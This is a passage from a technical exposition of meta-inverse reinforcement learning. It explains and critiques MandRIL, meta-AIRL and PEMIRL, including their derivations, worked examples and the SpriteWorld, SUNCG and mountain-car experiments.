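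5. Draw different demonstrations of the same task, solve for the policy under the adapted reward $r_\varphi$, and compare visits again to get the gradient of the held-out loss.
6. Carry that gradient back through the inner step to $\theta$, add the results for all the tasks in the batch, and update $\theta$.

With one inner step, the learner solves two planning problems per task in each round. Xu and colleagues trained with one to three inner steps, which requires up to four. They also note that if a training task's true reward is available, the learner can use it to compute the expert's exact visit counts instead of averaging a few trajectories. For their experiments, they built 1,000 training tasks and stored the optimal policy and visit counts for each, which saves time and removes noise from the held-out loss. However, if the inner step also uses exact counts, the learner adapts with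 better data in training than at meta-test, when it gets only a few trajectories.

At meta-test, the learner needs only the inner update. It counts the visits in the new task's demonstrations, then runs a few steps of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL from $\theta$, solving one planning problem per step. Xu and colleagues found that performance kept improving for up to 20 steps, many more than they had used in training.

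The quadratic example shows one reason more steps can help. After a single step from 0.058, the parameter for B is still at 0.906 and needs more steps to reach 1. But that example cannot overfit, because the inner loss is the same function as the loss used to judge the result. With only a few demonstrations, more steps also fit their accidental features, just as the weights at the fork grew without limit after one trip to the left. Experiments found that 20 steps still helped from the learned start, but MAML's objective does not guarantee this.

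### What the held-out demonstrations teach

The fork with a dirt path and a grass path shows where the information in a learned starting reward comes from. Suppose the reward weights for goal and dirt both start at zero and the inner step size is 1. The expert goes left, over dirt to the goal. The model gave that route a probability of one half, so the inner step raises both weights by 0.5.

If the held-out demonstration comes from the same layout, the outer update also raises both weights by the same amount. The gap between goal and dirt in the starting reward therefore stays at zero after any number of such rounds.

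Suppose instead that the held-out demonstration comes from the rearranged layout, where grass leads to the goal and dirt to the empty field. The adapted reward gives each route a probability of one half, and the expert takes the route to the goal. The gradient of the held-out loss is now −0.5 for the goal and +0.5 for dirt, so the outer update raises the goal's starting reward and lowers dirt's. After enough such rounds, the goal's starting reward is well above dirt's. Adapting to one demonstration of a new task in the old layout does not change that gap, so the learner heads for the goal in either layout.

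The inner step never changes the gap in this example, so the learner can learn about it only from the outer updates. The choice of held-out demonstrations therefore matters more than the algorithm suggests, since MandRIL requires only that they not overlap with the demonstrations used in the inner step.

### Differentiating through the inner step

Step 6 is where MandRIL differs most from ordinary IRL. By the chain rule,

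$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{test}}(\varphi) = (I - \alpha H)\,\nabla_\varphi L^{\text{test}}(\varphi),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss at $\theta$. The factor $I - \alpha H$ measures how much of a change in the start survives the inner step. In the quadratic example it is 0.7 for task A and 0.1 for task B, so the outer update mostly ignores B, whose errors the inner step will repair anyway. If the learner replaces the factor with 1, as first-order MAML does to save computation, the start moves to 0.3 and the loss after one step doubles to 0.029. That is still much better than the average solution.

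For maximum-entropy IRL, $H$ has two parts. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of each state's reward with respect to each parameter. In this notation the gradient of the inner loss is $J^\top(\mathbb{E}[\mu]-\mu_{\mathcal D})$, where $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ stands for the policy's visits. Differentiating it again gives

$$H = \sum_l \big(\mathbb{E}[\mu_l]-\mu_{\mathcal D,l}\big)\frac{\partial^2 r_l}{\partial\theta^2} + J^\top C J, \qquad C_{lm} = \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mu_l]}{\partial r_m}.$$

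The first part comes from the curvature of the network and is zero when the reward is linear in its parameters. The second part arises because changing the reward also changes the policy. The matrix $C$ measures how visits to state $l$ change when the reward of state $m$ rises.

When the dynamics are deterministic, $C$ has a simple form. The model gives a trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its visits times the rewards, so the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $r_m$ is its own visits to $m$ minus the average visits to $m$. Multiplying by the visits to $l$ and averaging over trajectories gives

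$$C_{lm} = \mathbb{E}[\mu_l\,\mu_m] - \mathbb{E}[\mu_l]\,\mathbb{E}[\mu_m],$$

which is the covariance of the two visit counts.

Xu and colleagues derive this covariance matrix in an appendix, but their meta-gradient formula uses a diagonal matrix instead, which keeps only the effect of each state's reward on visits to that same state. This appears to be a mistake, because raising the reward in one state also draws the agent away from others.

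Two equally likely routes, one through state 1 and the other through state 2, are enough to check it. The full matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the reward of state 1 by 0.1 raises the probability of the first route from 0.500 to 0.525 and lowers that of the second from 0.500 to 0.475. These changes are 0.25 and −0.25 times the increase in reward. The diagonal formula includes only the first, so the terms it omits are as large in magnitude as the ones it keeps.

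The error changes how much the outer update corrects for what the inner step has already learned. A parameter that raises both rewards equally has no effect on behaviour, so its true curvature is 0. A parameter that raises one reward and lowers the other by the same amount has a true curvature of 1. The diagonal formula gives 0.5 for both. With an inner step of 0.5, the correct factors are 1 and 0.5, but the diagonal formula gives 0.75 for both, so it doesn't separate parameters that affect behaviour from those that don't.

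Xu and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or released their code, so it is unclear whether their experiments used the full covariance or its diagonal. The choice may well have had little effect on their results, because with a small step size $I - \alpha H$ is close to the identity in either version. First-order MAML, which omits $H$, also achieved most of the benefit in the quadratic example.

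The exact version also needn't take much computation. The learner needs only the product of $C$ with one vector $v$, so it never has to store $C$ itself, which would have 160,000 entries for a grid of 400 cells. This product is the rate at which the visits change as the rewards move in the direction $v$. Solving one extra planning problem, with the rewards shifted slightly in that direction, gives a good approximation of it.

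### Stopping early as a prior

Xu and colleagues argue that the learned starting parameters act as a prior over rewards, because a few gradient steps can't move far from them. They draw on Grant and colleagues (2018), who showed that for a linear model, a few steps of gradient descent give the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting parameters.

The single-parameter case shows how this works. Suppose a task's loss has curvature $h$ and its optimum at $\varphi^*$. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to the optimum by $1-\alpha h$, so after $n$ steps the remaining fraction is $q = (1-\alpha h)^n$. Now suppose that the learner instead adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\varphi-\theta)^2$ and minimises the total exactly, as in the method with a shared average. The remaining fraction is then $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$. The two procedures give the same answer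 when

$$\lambda = \frac{h\,q}{1-q},$$

which for a single step is $1/\alpha - h$. With a step of 0.3, one step on task A is equivalent to a penalty of 2.33, five steps to 0.20 and twenty steps to 0.0008. Taking more steps therefore means trusting the prior less.

On this account, the twenty steps that helped Xu and colleagues would nearly erase a prior in any direction that the demonstrations determine well. A smaller step size would preserve more of it. With $\alpha h = 0.01$, for example, 82% of the distance would remain after twenty steps. In directions that the demonstrations don't determine at all, such as the gap between goal and dirt, the curvature is zero, so the parameters stay where they started however long the descent runs.

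This prior differs from the Gaussian prior behind the shared average in two ways. First, its strength varies by direction and depends on the curvature of the new task's loss, whereas a true prior would be fixed before the learner saw anything of the task. Second, its centre can differ from the expected solution across tasks. If A and B are equally likely, the mean of their solutions is 0.5, but MAML puts the start at 0.058 because it chooses the start for the result it produces after a fixed amount of descent. The start is therefore a prior only in a loose sense.

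The match with Bayesian inference is exact only if the log-probability of the data is quadratic in the parameters, which it isn't in IRL, even with a linear reward. At the fork, one step of size 1 from zero puts both weights at 0.5. The curvature at zero, for equal changes in both weights, is 0.5, so the formula gives a penalty of $1/1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The most probable weights under that penalty are close to the adapted ones, at 0.52 each. In a deep network the approximation is much rougher, and Xu and colleagues say that the adapted parameters are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any such prior. They see more fully Bayesian inference as a possible extension. MandRIL returns one reward and doesn't measure how uncertain it is.

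### Meta-AIRL

MandRIL needs a planner that can sweep over every state. Gleave and Habryka, working independently at about the same time, wanted a method that would also work for simulated robots. They applied meta-learning to adversarial IRL, which uses sampling instead of planning, and called the result meta-AIRL. Because adversarial IRL already takes a lot of computation, they chose Reptile (Nichol and colleagues, 2018), a relative of MAML that needs less.

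Reptile has no held-out loss and no second derivatives. The learner picks a task, trains on it for $N$ steps from the current start $\theta$ to reach $\varphi_N$, and moves the start part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\varphi_N - \theta).$$

With $N = 1$, Reptile is joint training on all the tasks, and in the quadratic example it settles at the average solution. With $N = 2$ and plain gradient descent, its update is proportional to the sum of the gradient at the start, which joint training would use, and the gradient after one step, which first-order MAML would use. This is why Gleave and Habryka call Reptile an approximation to first-order MAML when $N$ is at least 2. If the learner trains to convergence on each task, Reptile settles at the plain average of the tasks' solutions.

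The table compares these rules on the two quadratic tasks, with inner steps of 0.3.

| Rule for choosing the start | Start | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, or Reptile with one step | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.139 |
| Reptile with two steps | 0.66 | 0.391 | 0.108 |
| Reptile, training to convergence | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.065 |
| First-order MAML | 0.30 | 0.780 | 0.029 |
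| MAML | 0.058 | 1.33 | 0.014 |

Reptile does worst of the meta-learning methods here, but the comparison exaggerates its weakness. Its starting parameters would do better relative to the others if the new task also got many gradient steps. Gleave and Habryka report that on few-shot supervised learning, Reptile matches algorithms that need more computation. Reptile also avoids some of the trouble with averaging separately trained networks. Every task's training begins at the same parameters and lasts a limited number of steps, so hidden units mostly keep corresponding roles across the tasks' networks.

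The missing held-out loss does matter for IRL, though, because Reptile never tests whether the adapted reward explains demonstrations that weren't used to adapt it. At the fork, Reptile would learn to reward the goal more than dirt only if the demonstrations used for its ordinary training steps distinguished the two.

Meta-AIRL runs $N$ steps of adversarial IRL as the inner loop, which raises a problem that supervised learning doesn't have. Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside the reward. Reptile gives the reward network a shared start but leaves open which policy each task should begin with. Gleave and Habryka implemented two answers:

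- **Random policies.** The learner starts a fresh random policy each time it picks a task. They expected this to work in simple environments, where random behaviour reaches most of the states, and to fail in harder ones. A random policy for a walking robot, for instance, would mostly produce examples of falling over.
- **Task-specific policies.** The learner keeps one policy per task and resumes it whenever that task comes up again. The reward network then learns to adapt against policies of varying skill. But a policy improves only when its task comes up, and in the meantime the shared reward moves on. If too long passes between visits, many policies become badly suited to the current reward and training slows down. Gleave and Habryka therefore recommend training on small groups of tasks at a time.

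A new task has no stored policy. If its policy starts out random, the reward network receives behaviour of a kind that the task-specific version used only early in meta-training. The random version therefore matches this part of meta-test more closely.

### What each method needs

The biggest practical difference is in what the learner must know about the dynamics. MandRIL solves for the optimal policy at every inner step, so it needs the transition probabilities and a finite set of states small enough to sweep through. On a 20 by 20 grid with eight moves, one sweep covers 3,200 state-action pairs. Dividing each joint of a seven-jointed robot arm into ten positions would give ten million states, before counting velocities.

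Meta-AIRL never needs the transition dynamics, because adversarial IRL works from samples, though Gleave and Habryka write that it learns them. The learner has to collect those samples at meta-test as well as in meta-training. This takes computer time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would mean trial and error on every new task, starting with an incompetent policy.

| | MandRIL | Meta-AIRL |
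|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | Required | Not required |
| Running policies in the environment | Not required | Required, in a simulator or for real |
| States | Finite, few enough for planning | May be continuous |
| Computation per task in each round | One planning problem per inner step, and one for the held-out loss | $N$ rounds of sampling, classifier training and policy improvement |
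| Held-out demonstrations | Required | Not required |
| Second derivatives | Required | Not required |
| Policies to store | None | None, or one per training task |

It is hard to say whether MandRIL or Meta-AIRL needs less computation overall. MandRIL solves its planning problems exactly, which is quick on a small grid, but the computation grows steeply with the number of states. Adversarial IRL avoids that growth but replaces each exact calculation with many noisy samples, and its adversarial training may not converge. Gleave and Habryka therefore regard the two methods as complementary. Meta-AIRL also inherits the weaknesses of adversarial IRL, which struggled on their robot tasks even when it learned a single task from ample data.

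## Do learned starting rewards beat learning each reward from scratch?

MandRIL beat learning from scratch in both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, by a wide margin in one and a modest margin in the other. Meta-AIRL did no better than learning from scratch in either of Gleave and Habryka's tests. All of these experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and took place in simple simulated worlds, and differences in their designs explain much of the difference in results.

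### SpriteWorld

Xu and colleagues built a navigation problem called SpriteWorld, using pictures from the video game StarCraft, to test whether a learner can infer the reward from pixels instead of hand-picked features. Each environment is an 80 by 80 colour image of grass, dirt and other terrain, with three sprites (small pictures of buildings or characters) placed on it. The underlying grid has 20 by 20 cells, which gives 400 states. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and an episode lasts at most 15 steps.

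In each task one sprite is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The agent loses 8 points on an obstacle, 2 on a grass cell and 1 on a dirt cell. The expert therefore walks around obstacles and accepts a route over dirt up to twice as long as the route over grass. The reward network takes the image and predicts a reward for each of the 400 cells.

With 100 sprites there are 161,700 possible sets of three, and the 1,000 meta-training environments cover less than 1% of them. But each sprite appears in about 30 of those environments on average, so a test task with familiar sprites is a new combination of objects that the network was trained on many times, some of them in several poses.

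Xu and colleagues used 32 test tasks. For each one, they gave the learner demonstrations in a single layout, then tested the adapted reward with the same sprites in new positions. They also kept the test sprites away from the edge of the image, where an agent might never need to avoid them.

They scored each reward by its expected value difference,

$$\mathrm{EVD} = V(\pi_{r^*}) - V(\pi_{\hat r}),$$

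where $\pi_{r^*}$ is the optimal policy for the true reward, $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the optimal policy for the inferred reward, and $V$ is the true reward that a policy earns on average. Suppose the best route to the goal crosses ten dirt cells, for a total of −10, and the inferred reward sends the agent over six grass cells and one obstacle cell, for a total of −20. The expected value difference is then 10. A difference of zero means that acting on the inferred reward loses nothing.

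The experiments compared MandRIL with learning from scratch and with three other methods. All the methods shared the same basic network. Average-gradient pre-training fitted a single reward to all the training tasks, then fine-tuned it on the new task's demonstrations. The other two methods computed a reward without any gradient steps on the new task. One was a demonstration-conditioned network, which took the image and a map of the cells that the expert had visited. The other was a recurrent network, which took the image and the expert's positions in sequence.

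The last two are general-purpose meta-learners, which Xu and colleagues adapted to IRL because they knew of no earlier method for this problem. These networks must learn during meta-training how a demonstration relates to a reward. MandRIL doesn't need to learn this because each of its inner steps already follows the maximum-entropy gradient.

With only a few demonstrations, MandRIL lost far less reward than any other method. It did about as well in the new layout as in the one where it had adapted. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the other methods fitted the demonstrated layout but did badly when the sprites moved. The recurrent network lost more than 60 points. Its policies must have run into obstacles or missed the goal, because walking on grass instead of dirt for all 15 steps loses only 15 more points.

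Learning from scratch was the strongest competitor and the only one to match MandRIL, which it did at about 20 demonstrations. MandRIL's advantage with few demonstrations also held for sprites not used in meta-training.

### Why one demonstration goes further with a learned start

The from-scratch learner must fit a five-layer network with about 685,000 parameters to one demonstration that visits at most 15 or 16 cells. Each cell's reward depends on a window of 30 by 30 pixels, which is more than seven cells wide. The network can therefore fit the demonstration by rewarding almost any pattern in that window, such as a bend in the border between grass and dirt near the goal. When the sprites move, that pattern no longer helps locate the goal.

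More demonstrations help because the maximum-entropy expert varies its route. Over 20 demonstrations, accidental features of any single path matter less, and most of the paths share the goal.

A learner trained on 1,000 environments needs much less information from a new demonstration. In every task, dirt is preferred to grass and two of the three sprites are obstacles, so in principle the demonstration only has to show which sprite is the goal. Similarly, the demonstrations in Gleave and Habryka's gridworld only had to show which metal the expert wanted. The shrinking advantage also fits the one-weight example, where the prior helped a lot after one demonstration and little after twenty.

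The comparison counts only the demonstrations of the new task. MandRIL also needs at least two demonstrations of each training task, one for the inner step and one held out, so 1,000 training tasks would take at least 2,000. It can save at most 19 demonstrations per new task compared with a from-scratch learner that needs 20. Someone who had to collect every demonstration by hand would therefore save demonstrations overall only after more than a hundred new tasks, though someone who already had the recordings would benefit from the first new task. In SpriteWorld, a planner solved the training tasks, so the demonstrations took computer time to produce.

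### Pre-training that makes things worse

Average-gradient pre-training did worse than starting from random parameters. This negative transfer is surprising at first, because fine-tuning a network already trained on related data is common practice. When Xu and colleagues pre-trained on a single task instead of all of them, the result was about the same as starting from random parameters, so the harm came from combining the tasks.

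The fine-tuning used only the new task's demonstrations, so they were not diluted as they were in the gridworld's pooled baseline. The pre-trained parameters must therefore have been a bad starting point.

The design of SpriteWorld suggests why. Each sprite is the goal in about 10 of the training environments and an obstacle in about 20, so the best single reward function for all the tasks gives every sprite roughly the same reward. Pre-training therefore doesn't teach the network to tell sprites apart. When a demonstration of a new task then ends at one sprite, gradient descent raises the reward of whatever features that sprite has. If the network has only learned to detect sprites in general, this also raises the reward of the two obstacles.

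MandRIL avoids this because its outer update depends on the reward after adaptation. Suppose the inner step raises the reward of the goal and the obstacles together. The adapted reward then makes routes through the obstacles too likely and the held-out demonstrations unlikely, so the outer update changes the starting parameters. Over many rounds, these updates favour features that let a few gradient steps separate one sprite from another. The starting reward can treat all sprites alike, as long as the network's features distinguish them.

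This explanation is a conjecture. Another possibility is that long pre-training leaves the network in a region where small gradient steps have little effect. Either way, the experiment shows that the same data from other tasks can help or hurt, depending on whether training optimizes the network's performance before adaptation or after it.

### Simulated houses

In a later version of their paper, Xu and colleagues added an experiment in SUNCG, a collection of synthetic three-dimensional houses. Of its 1,413 tasks, 697 required the agent to navigate to a target, and 716 required it to pick up an object and take it somewhere. They meta-trained the learner on 1,004 tasks and tested it on the rest. Of the test tasks, 236 had new combinations of objects and locations in the same houses, and 173 were in houses the learner had never entered.

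Each state is a position on a grid and the direction the agent faces. The network receives a panorama from that position as four 32 by 24 images, whose channels mark the kinds of objects in view. This is easier than SpriteWorld because the network doesn't have to learn to recognise objects from raw colours, but harder because the agent sees only what is visible from where it stands.

Xu and colleagues reused tasks from earlier work, in which the agent always started from the same place. A learner could solve such a task by memorising the demonstrated path, so they began every episode with a 30-step random walk. The agent then had at most 40 steps to finish the task. The learner received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows success rates for the new combinations in familiar houses, averaged over three random seeds.

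| Type of task | From scratch | MandRIL | Share of failures that MandRIL removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 42.4% | 52.3% | 17% |
| Navigation | 87.9% | 90.7% | 23% |

MandRIL's lead is nearly 10 percentage points on pick-and-place and under 3 on navigation. Learning from scratch already solved almost nine in ten navigation tasks, which left less room for improvement. MandRIL removed a similar share of failures in both types of task. Average-gradient pre-training again did worse than learning from scratch.

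The comparison was reasonably fair to the from-scratch learner. Xu and colleagues tuned its step size and number of training steps, and let it use momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent. MandRIL adapted with plain gradient descent in at most ten steps.

MandRIL's reported total success rate on these tasks, 77.3%, doesn't match its rates of 52.3% on pick-and-place and 90.7% on navigation. The total should be the average of those two rates, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, so a total of 77.3% would mean that only 35% of the test tasks were pick-and-place. But DAgger, which learns to copy the expert's actions, scored 1.0% on pick-and-place, 12.8% on navigation and 7.5% in total on the same tasks, which implies that about 45% were pick-and-place. That is close to the even split in the collection as a whole. MandRIL's total would be about 73% if 45% of the tasks were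 pick-and-place, and about 72% with an even split. The total for unseen houses is too high in the same way.

The figures for the two types are better to use, although the mistake could be in one of them instead of in the total. With the same weighting, learning from scratch would score about 67%, so MandRIL's overall lead would be about 6 points. Comparing 77.3% with 67% would make the lead look like 10 points.

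The navigation result is also less certain than it looks in the table. If 45% of the 236 test tasks are pick-and-place, about 130 are navigation tasks, and the 2.8-point gap amounts to fewer than four of them. A different draw of test tasks could easily reverse it. The pick-and-place gap amounts to ten or eleven of about 106 tasks, which is better evidence of a real gain, though the sample is still not large.

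### A car between two flags

Gleave and Habryka tested meta-AIRL on a problem with continuous states, a symmetric version of the standard mountain-car task. A car sits in a valley between two mountains, each with a flag on top. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal flag and loses 100 for reaching the other, a decoy. Touching either flag ends the episode, and using the engine also reduces the reward.

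They compared meta-AIRL with ordinary adversarial IRL trained only on the new task. For each method, they first measured how well the policy trained alongside the reward performed. Then they trained a new policy on the finished reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured that policy's performance.

In the first test, the goal was always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. Meta-AIRL learned near-optimal behaviour, but so did ordinary adversarial IRL. The environment is so simple that the learner can get nearly all the information it needs from a single trajectory up the left mountain, so other tasks could add little.

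In the second test, the goal was the blue flag in one task and the red flag in the other, and the two flags swapped sides at random between episodes. The state included both flags' positions. Ordinary adversarial IRL couldn't reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-AIRL also failed.

The learner meta-trained on two tasks and then adapted to one of them, so the first test doesn't measure how well meta-AIRL adapts to a new task. The failure in the second test is more informative, because meta-AIRL had already trained on that task. Gleave and Habryka also report the best of five random seeds, so typical runs were no better than these results and may have been worse.

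They attribute the failure to the expert's two modes of behaviour. The expert climbs the left mountain in half the episodes and the right one in the other half. The state includes the flags' positions, so it determines the best action, and a neural network could represent the whole policy. They conjecture that the policy is hard to learn because adversarial IRL suffers from something like mode collapse, a well-known fault of generative adversarial networks in which the generator produces only one of the kinds of sample in its data. A collapsed policy might always drive left. It would earn 100 in half the episodes and lose 100 in the other half, averaging zero before the penalty for using the engine, so it would do worse than a car that never moved.

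This explains why meta-learning didn't help. If the inner runs of adversarial IRL make no consistent progress on their tasks, Reptile can't learn a good starting point from their final parameters.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having two modes, however, because the second test also needs a more complicated reward. When the goal is always on the left, the reward only has to be high at the far left. When the flags change sides, it has to be high wherever the car's position matches the blue flag's, which depends on two parts of the state. A cleaner test would have had two modes and a simple reward, for example with both flags as goals and an expert that drives to each of them half the time.

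The second weakness Gleave and Habryka found is that training a new policy on the learned reward failed from most random starting points, even when the policy trained alongside the reward did well. They describe this as the reward overfitting to the policy. Late in training, the policy visits much the same states as the expert, so the classifier, and therefore the reward, gets little correction in other states. A new policy moves more or less at random at first, through states where the reward may be meaningless, and may never reach the states where the reward is accurate.

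This is especially harmful for meta-AIRL, because it learns a starting point for the reward network but not for the policy. Gleave and Habryka suggest learning both together, though they thought this would first require much better methods for meta-learning policies. Later in 2019, *SMILe*, by Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, introduced a meta-IRL method built around policies that take the task's context as an input. Such a policy can carry skills from one task to the next, so it doesn't have to start a new task with random behaviour.

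## How is a reward inferred from one demonstration when the tasks are not labelled?

MandRIL and meta-AIRL both need demonstrations sorted by task, because each inner update fits the reward of one task, but recordings are often unsorted. A month of taxi trips, for example, contains many different goals, with no record of which driver had which goal. Yu and colleagues designed PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning) for data like this. Its learner starts with a mixed set of unlabelled demonstrations and isn't given the frequency of each task or the transition probabilities. It can't get more demonstrations from the experts, but it can run policies in the environment.

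PEMIRL represents the task by a context variable $m$, a small vector that might, for instance, hold the position of the goal in a navigation problem. The states, actions, starting distribution and dynamics are the same for every $m$, and only the reward differs. Three neural networks use the variable:

- The encoder $q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$ takes in a whole demonstration and gives a probability distribution over $m$.
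- The reward function $f_\theta(s,a,m)$ serves all the tasks, so that choosing $m$ chooses the reward.
- The policy $\pi_\omega(a \mid s,m)$ also serves all the tasks.

Let $p(m)$ be the probability of each task. Drawing $m$ from $p(m)$ and passing it through $f_\theta$ gives a prior over rewards that can have several separate peaks. If half of the experts want gold and half want silver, this prior can put half its weight on each of these two rewards. A Gaussian prior centred on the average reward has its peak at a mild interest in both.

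The encoder follows PEARL, a method for ordinary reinforcement learning across many tasks. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PEARL infers a context variable from the agent's experience on the current task and samples its value at the start of each episode. PEMIRL instead infers the variable from an expert's demonstration.

### Why a context variable may have no effect

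The learned reward may not depend on $m$ even when $m$ is an input. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. Half of the experts want to reach end A and the other half end B, and the demonstrations are unlabelled. A reward that is equal at both ends, whatever the value of $m$, makes a maximum-entropy agent go each way half the time, which reproduces the pool of demonstrations exactly.

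Now suppose $m$ can be 1 or 2, and the encoder picks its value by a coin toss, whatever the demonstration. The demonstrations with $m=1$ then have the same mixture of walks to A and B as those with $m=2$, so a reward that values both ends equally explains both groups. The classifier in adversarial IRL can't distinguish the policy from the experts, so training stops. But when a new expert walks to A, an agent following this reward still goes to B half the time.

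The same problem had come up in imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring a reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and it assumes that all the demonstrations come from a single expert. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) gave the policy an extra input, a code meant to select one kind of behaviour, and noted that a policy trained with GAIL could ignore the code.

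The InfoGAIL paper compared methods on an agent moving at constant speed in a plane. The unlabelled demonstrations traced three kinds of circle, and every method received a code with three possible values. Plain GAIL drew circles but did not separate the three kinds. InfoGAIL did separate them. Its objective adds a term to GAIL's that rewards the policy for behaviour from which another network can recover the code.

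InfoGAIL learns a policy, not a reward. It also assumes that the code is discrete and that the learner knows the probability of each value beforehand. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that the user has to specify the number of kinds of behaviour. PEMIRL keeps the extra term but drops the assumption that the probabilities are known. Unlike InfoGAIL's, its classifier also receives $m$, so if the encoder has already sorted the demonstrations by destination, the classifier will detect a policy that walks to the wrong one. PEMIRL therefore needs the extra term mainly to keep the encoder informative.

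### How much a walk reveals about its goal

The term comes from mutual information, which measures how much seeing a trajectory reduces the uncertainty about $m$:

$$I(m;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(m \mid \tau) - \log p(m)\big].$$

The average is over contexts drawn from $p(m)$ and trajectories drawn from the maximum-entropy model with reward $f_\theta(\cdot,\cdot,m)$. The posterior $p_\theta(m \mid \tau)$ is the probability of $m$ given the trajectory under that model, and computing it is intractable. Replacing it with the encoder gives a quantity that the learner can estimate,

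$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m),\ \tau \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid m)}\big[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\big],$$

which is the average log-probability that the encoder gives to the context that actually produced the trajectory. Adding the entropy of $p(m)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

In the corridor, suppose that $m$ points to one of the two ends and that reaching this end earns $g$ more than reaching the other. If $g = 0$, the walk reveals nothing about $m$. The best the encoder can do is to give each value a probability of one half, and the term is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$. If $g = \log 9$, or about 2.2, the agent goes to the indicated end 90% of the time. An encoder that guesses from the destination is then right 90% of the time, and if it also gives its guess a probability of 0.9, the term is

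$$0.9 \log 0.9 + 0.1 \log 0.1 \approx -0.325.$$

| Extra reward $g$ at the indicated end | Chance that the agent goes there | Information term | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.582 | 0.111 |
| 2.2 | 90% | −0.325 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.040 | 0.653 |

The last column is in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. With two equally likely goals, the maximum is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats.

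The encoder also has to be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. If it is right 90% of the time but assigns its guess a probability of 99.9%, the term falls to −0.692, about the same as for the coin toss.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the same numbers for imitation policies with a hidden variable. It proves that the variable must carry at least $\log K$ nats about the expert's action if a policy is to recover $K$ equally likely kinds of behaviour without error. With two kinds and an error rate of 10%, the bound is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$ nats. The paper also finds that a common training penalty, which pulls the encoder's output towards a fixed prior, can remove this information if the penalty is too strong. PEMIRL's information term instead encourages the variable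 to carry more information.

### From two conditions to one objective

A reward that sent the agent to the wrong end every time would also reveal $m$, so high mutual information does not guarantee a correct reward. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise the mutual information subject to two conditions. They state both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$, which is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same.

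The matching condition concerns behaviour. For each task, the reward must produce the same trajectories as the expert:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big)\big] = 0.$$

This is maximum-entropy IRL carried out separately for each value of $m$. The encoder condition requires the encoder to agree with the true posterior, so that it infers the right context from a new demonstration:

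$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(\tau)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(m \mid \tau)\,\|\,q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\big)\big] = 0.$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into a single expression, with a multiplier for each condition:

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; -I(m;\tau) + \alpha\,(\text{matching divergence}) + \beta\,(\text{encoder divergence}).$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ removes the intractable posterior. Written out, the mutual information and the encoder divergence together give

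$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(m) - \log p_\theta(m \mid \tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(m \mid \tau) - \log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\big],$$

and the two terms with $p_\theta(m \mid \tau)$ cancel. What remains is the average of $\log p(m)$, which is constant as long as the task distribution is fixed, minus $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$. With $\alpha = 1$ as well, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta,\psi}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}(\theta,\psi).$$

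Fixing the multipliers in advance turns the conditions into penalties, so the learner can violate them somewhat to gain information. Suppose the experts in the corridor are imperfect and reach the end they want nine times in ten. The matching condition then requires $g = 2.2$. But the information term always increases with $g$, so the best compromise sends the agent to the indicated end about 98% of the time, more often than the real experts reach it.

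In their experiments, Yu and colleagues multiplied the information term by 0.1. In the corridor, this lowers the compromise to about 92%, much closer to the expert. They describe the scaling as a change in $\beta$, but the posterior cancels only at $\beta = 1$. The scaled objective corresponds to keeping $\beta$ at 1 and raising $\alpha$ to 10, which puts more weight on matching the expert.

### Estimating the objective from samples

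The learner can't compute either part of the objective directly, because both involve the model's distribution over all possible trajectories. For the matching part, Yu and colleagues use adversarial IRL, with $m$ as an extra input to the reward, the policy and the classifier $D_\theta$.

The information term needs trajectories drawn from $p_\theta(\tau \mid m)$. Yu and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that the policy's trajectories have exactly this distribution if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is fully trained on the signal $\log D_\theta - \log(1-D_\theta)$. As in ordinary adversarial IRL, this signal trains the policy to maximise the learned reward plus a bonus for unpredictability.

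The result depends on deterministic dynamics. When outcomes are random, the policy's samples do not follow the exponential formula, as in the example of the shortcut with the penalty of −100. The result also assumes that the policy is fully trained, but in practice the learner improves it only a little before the reward changes again.

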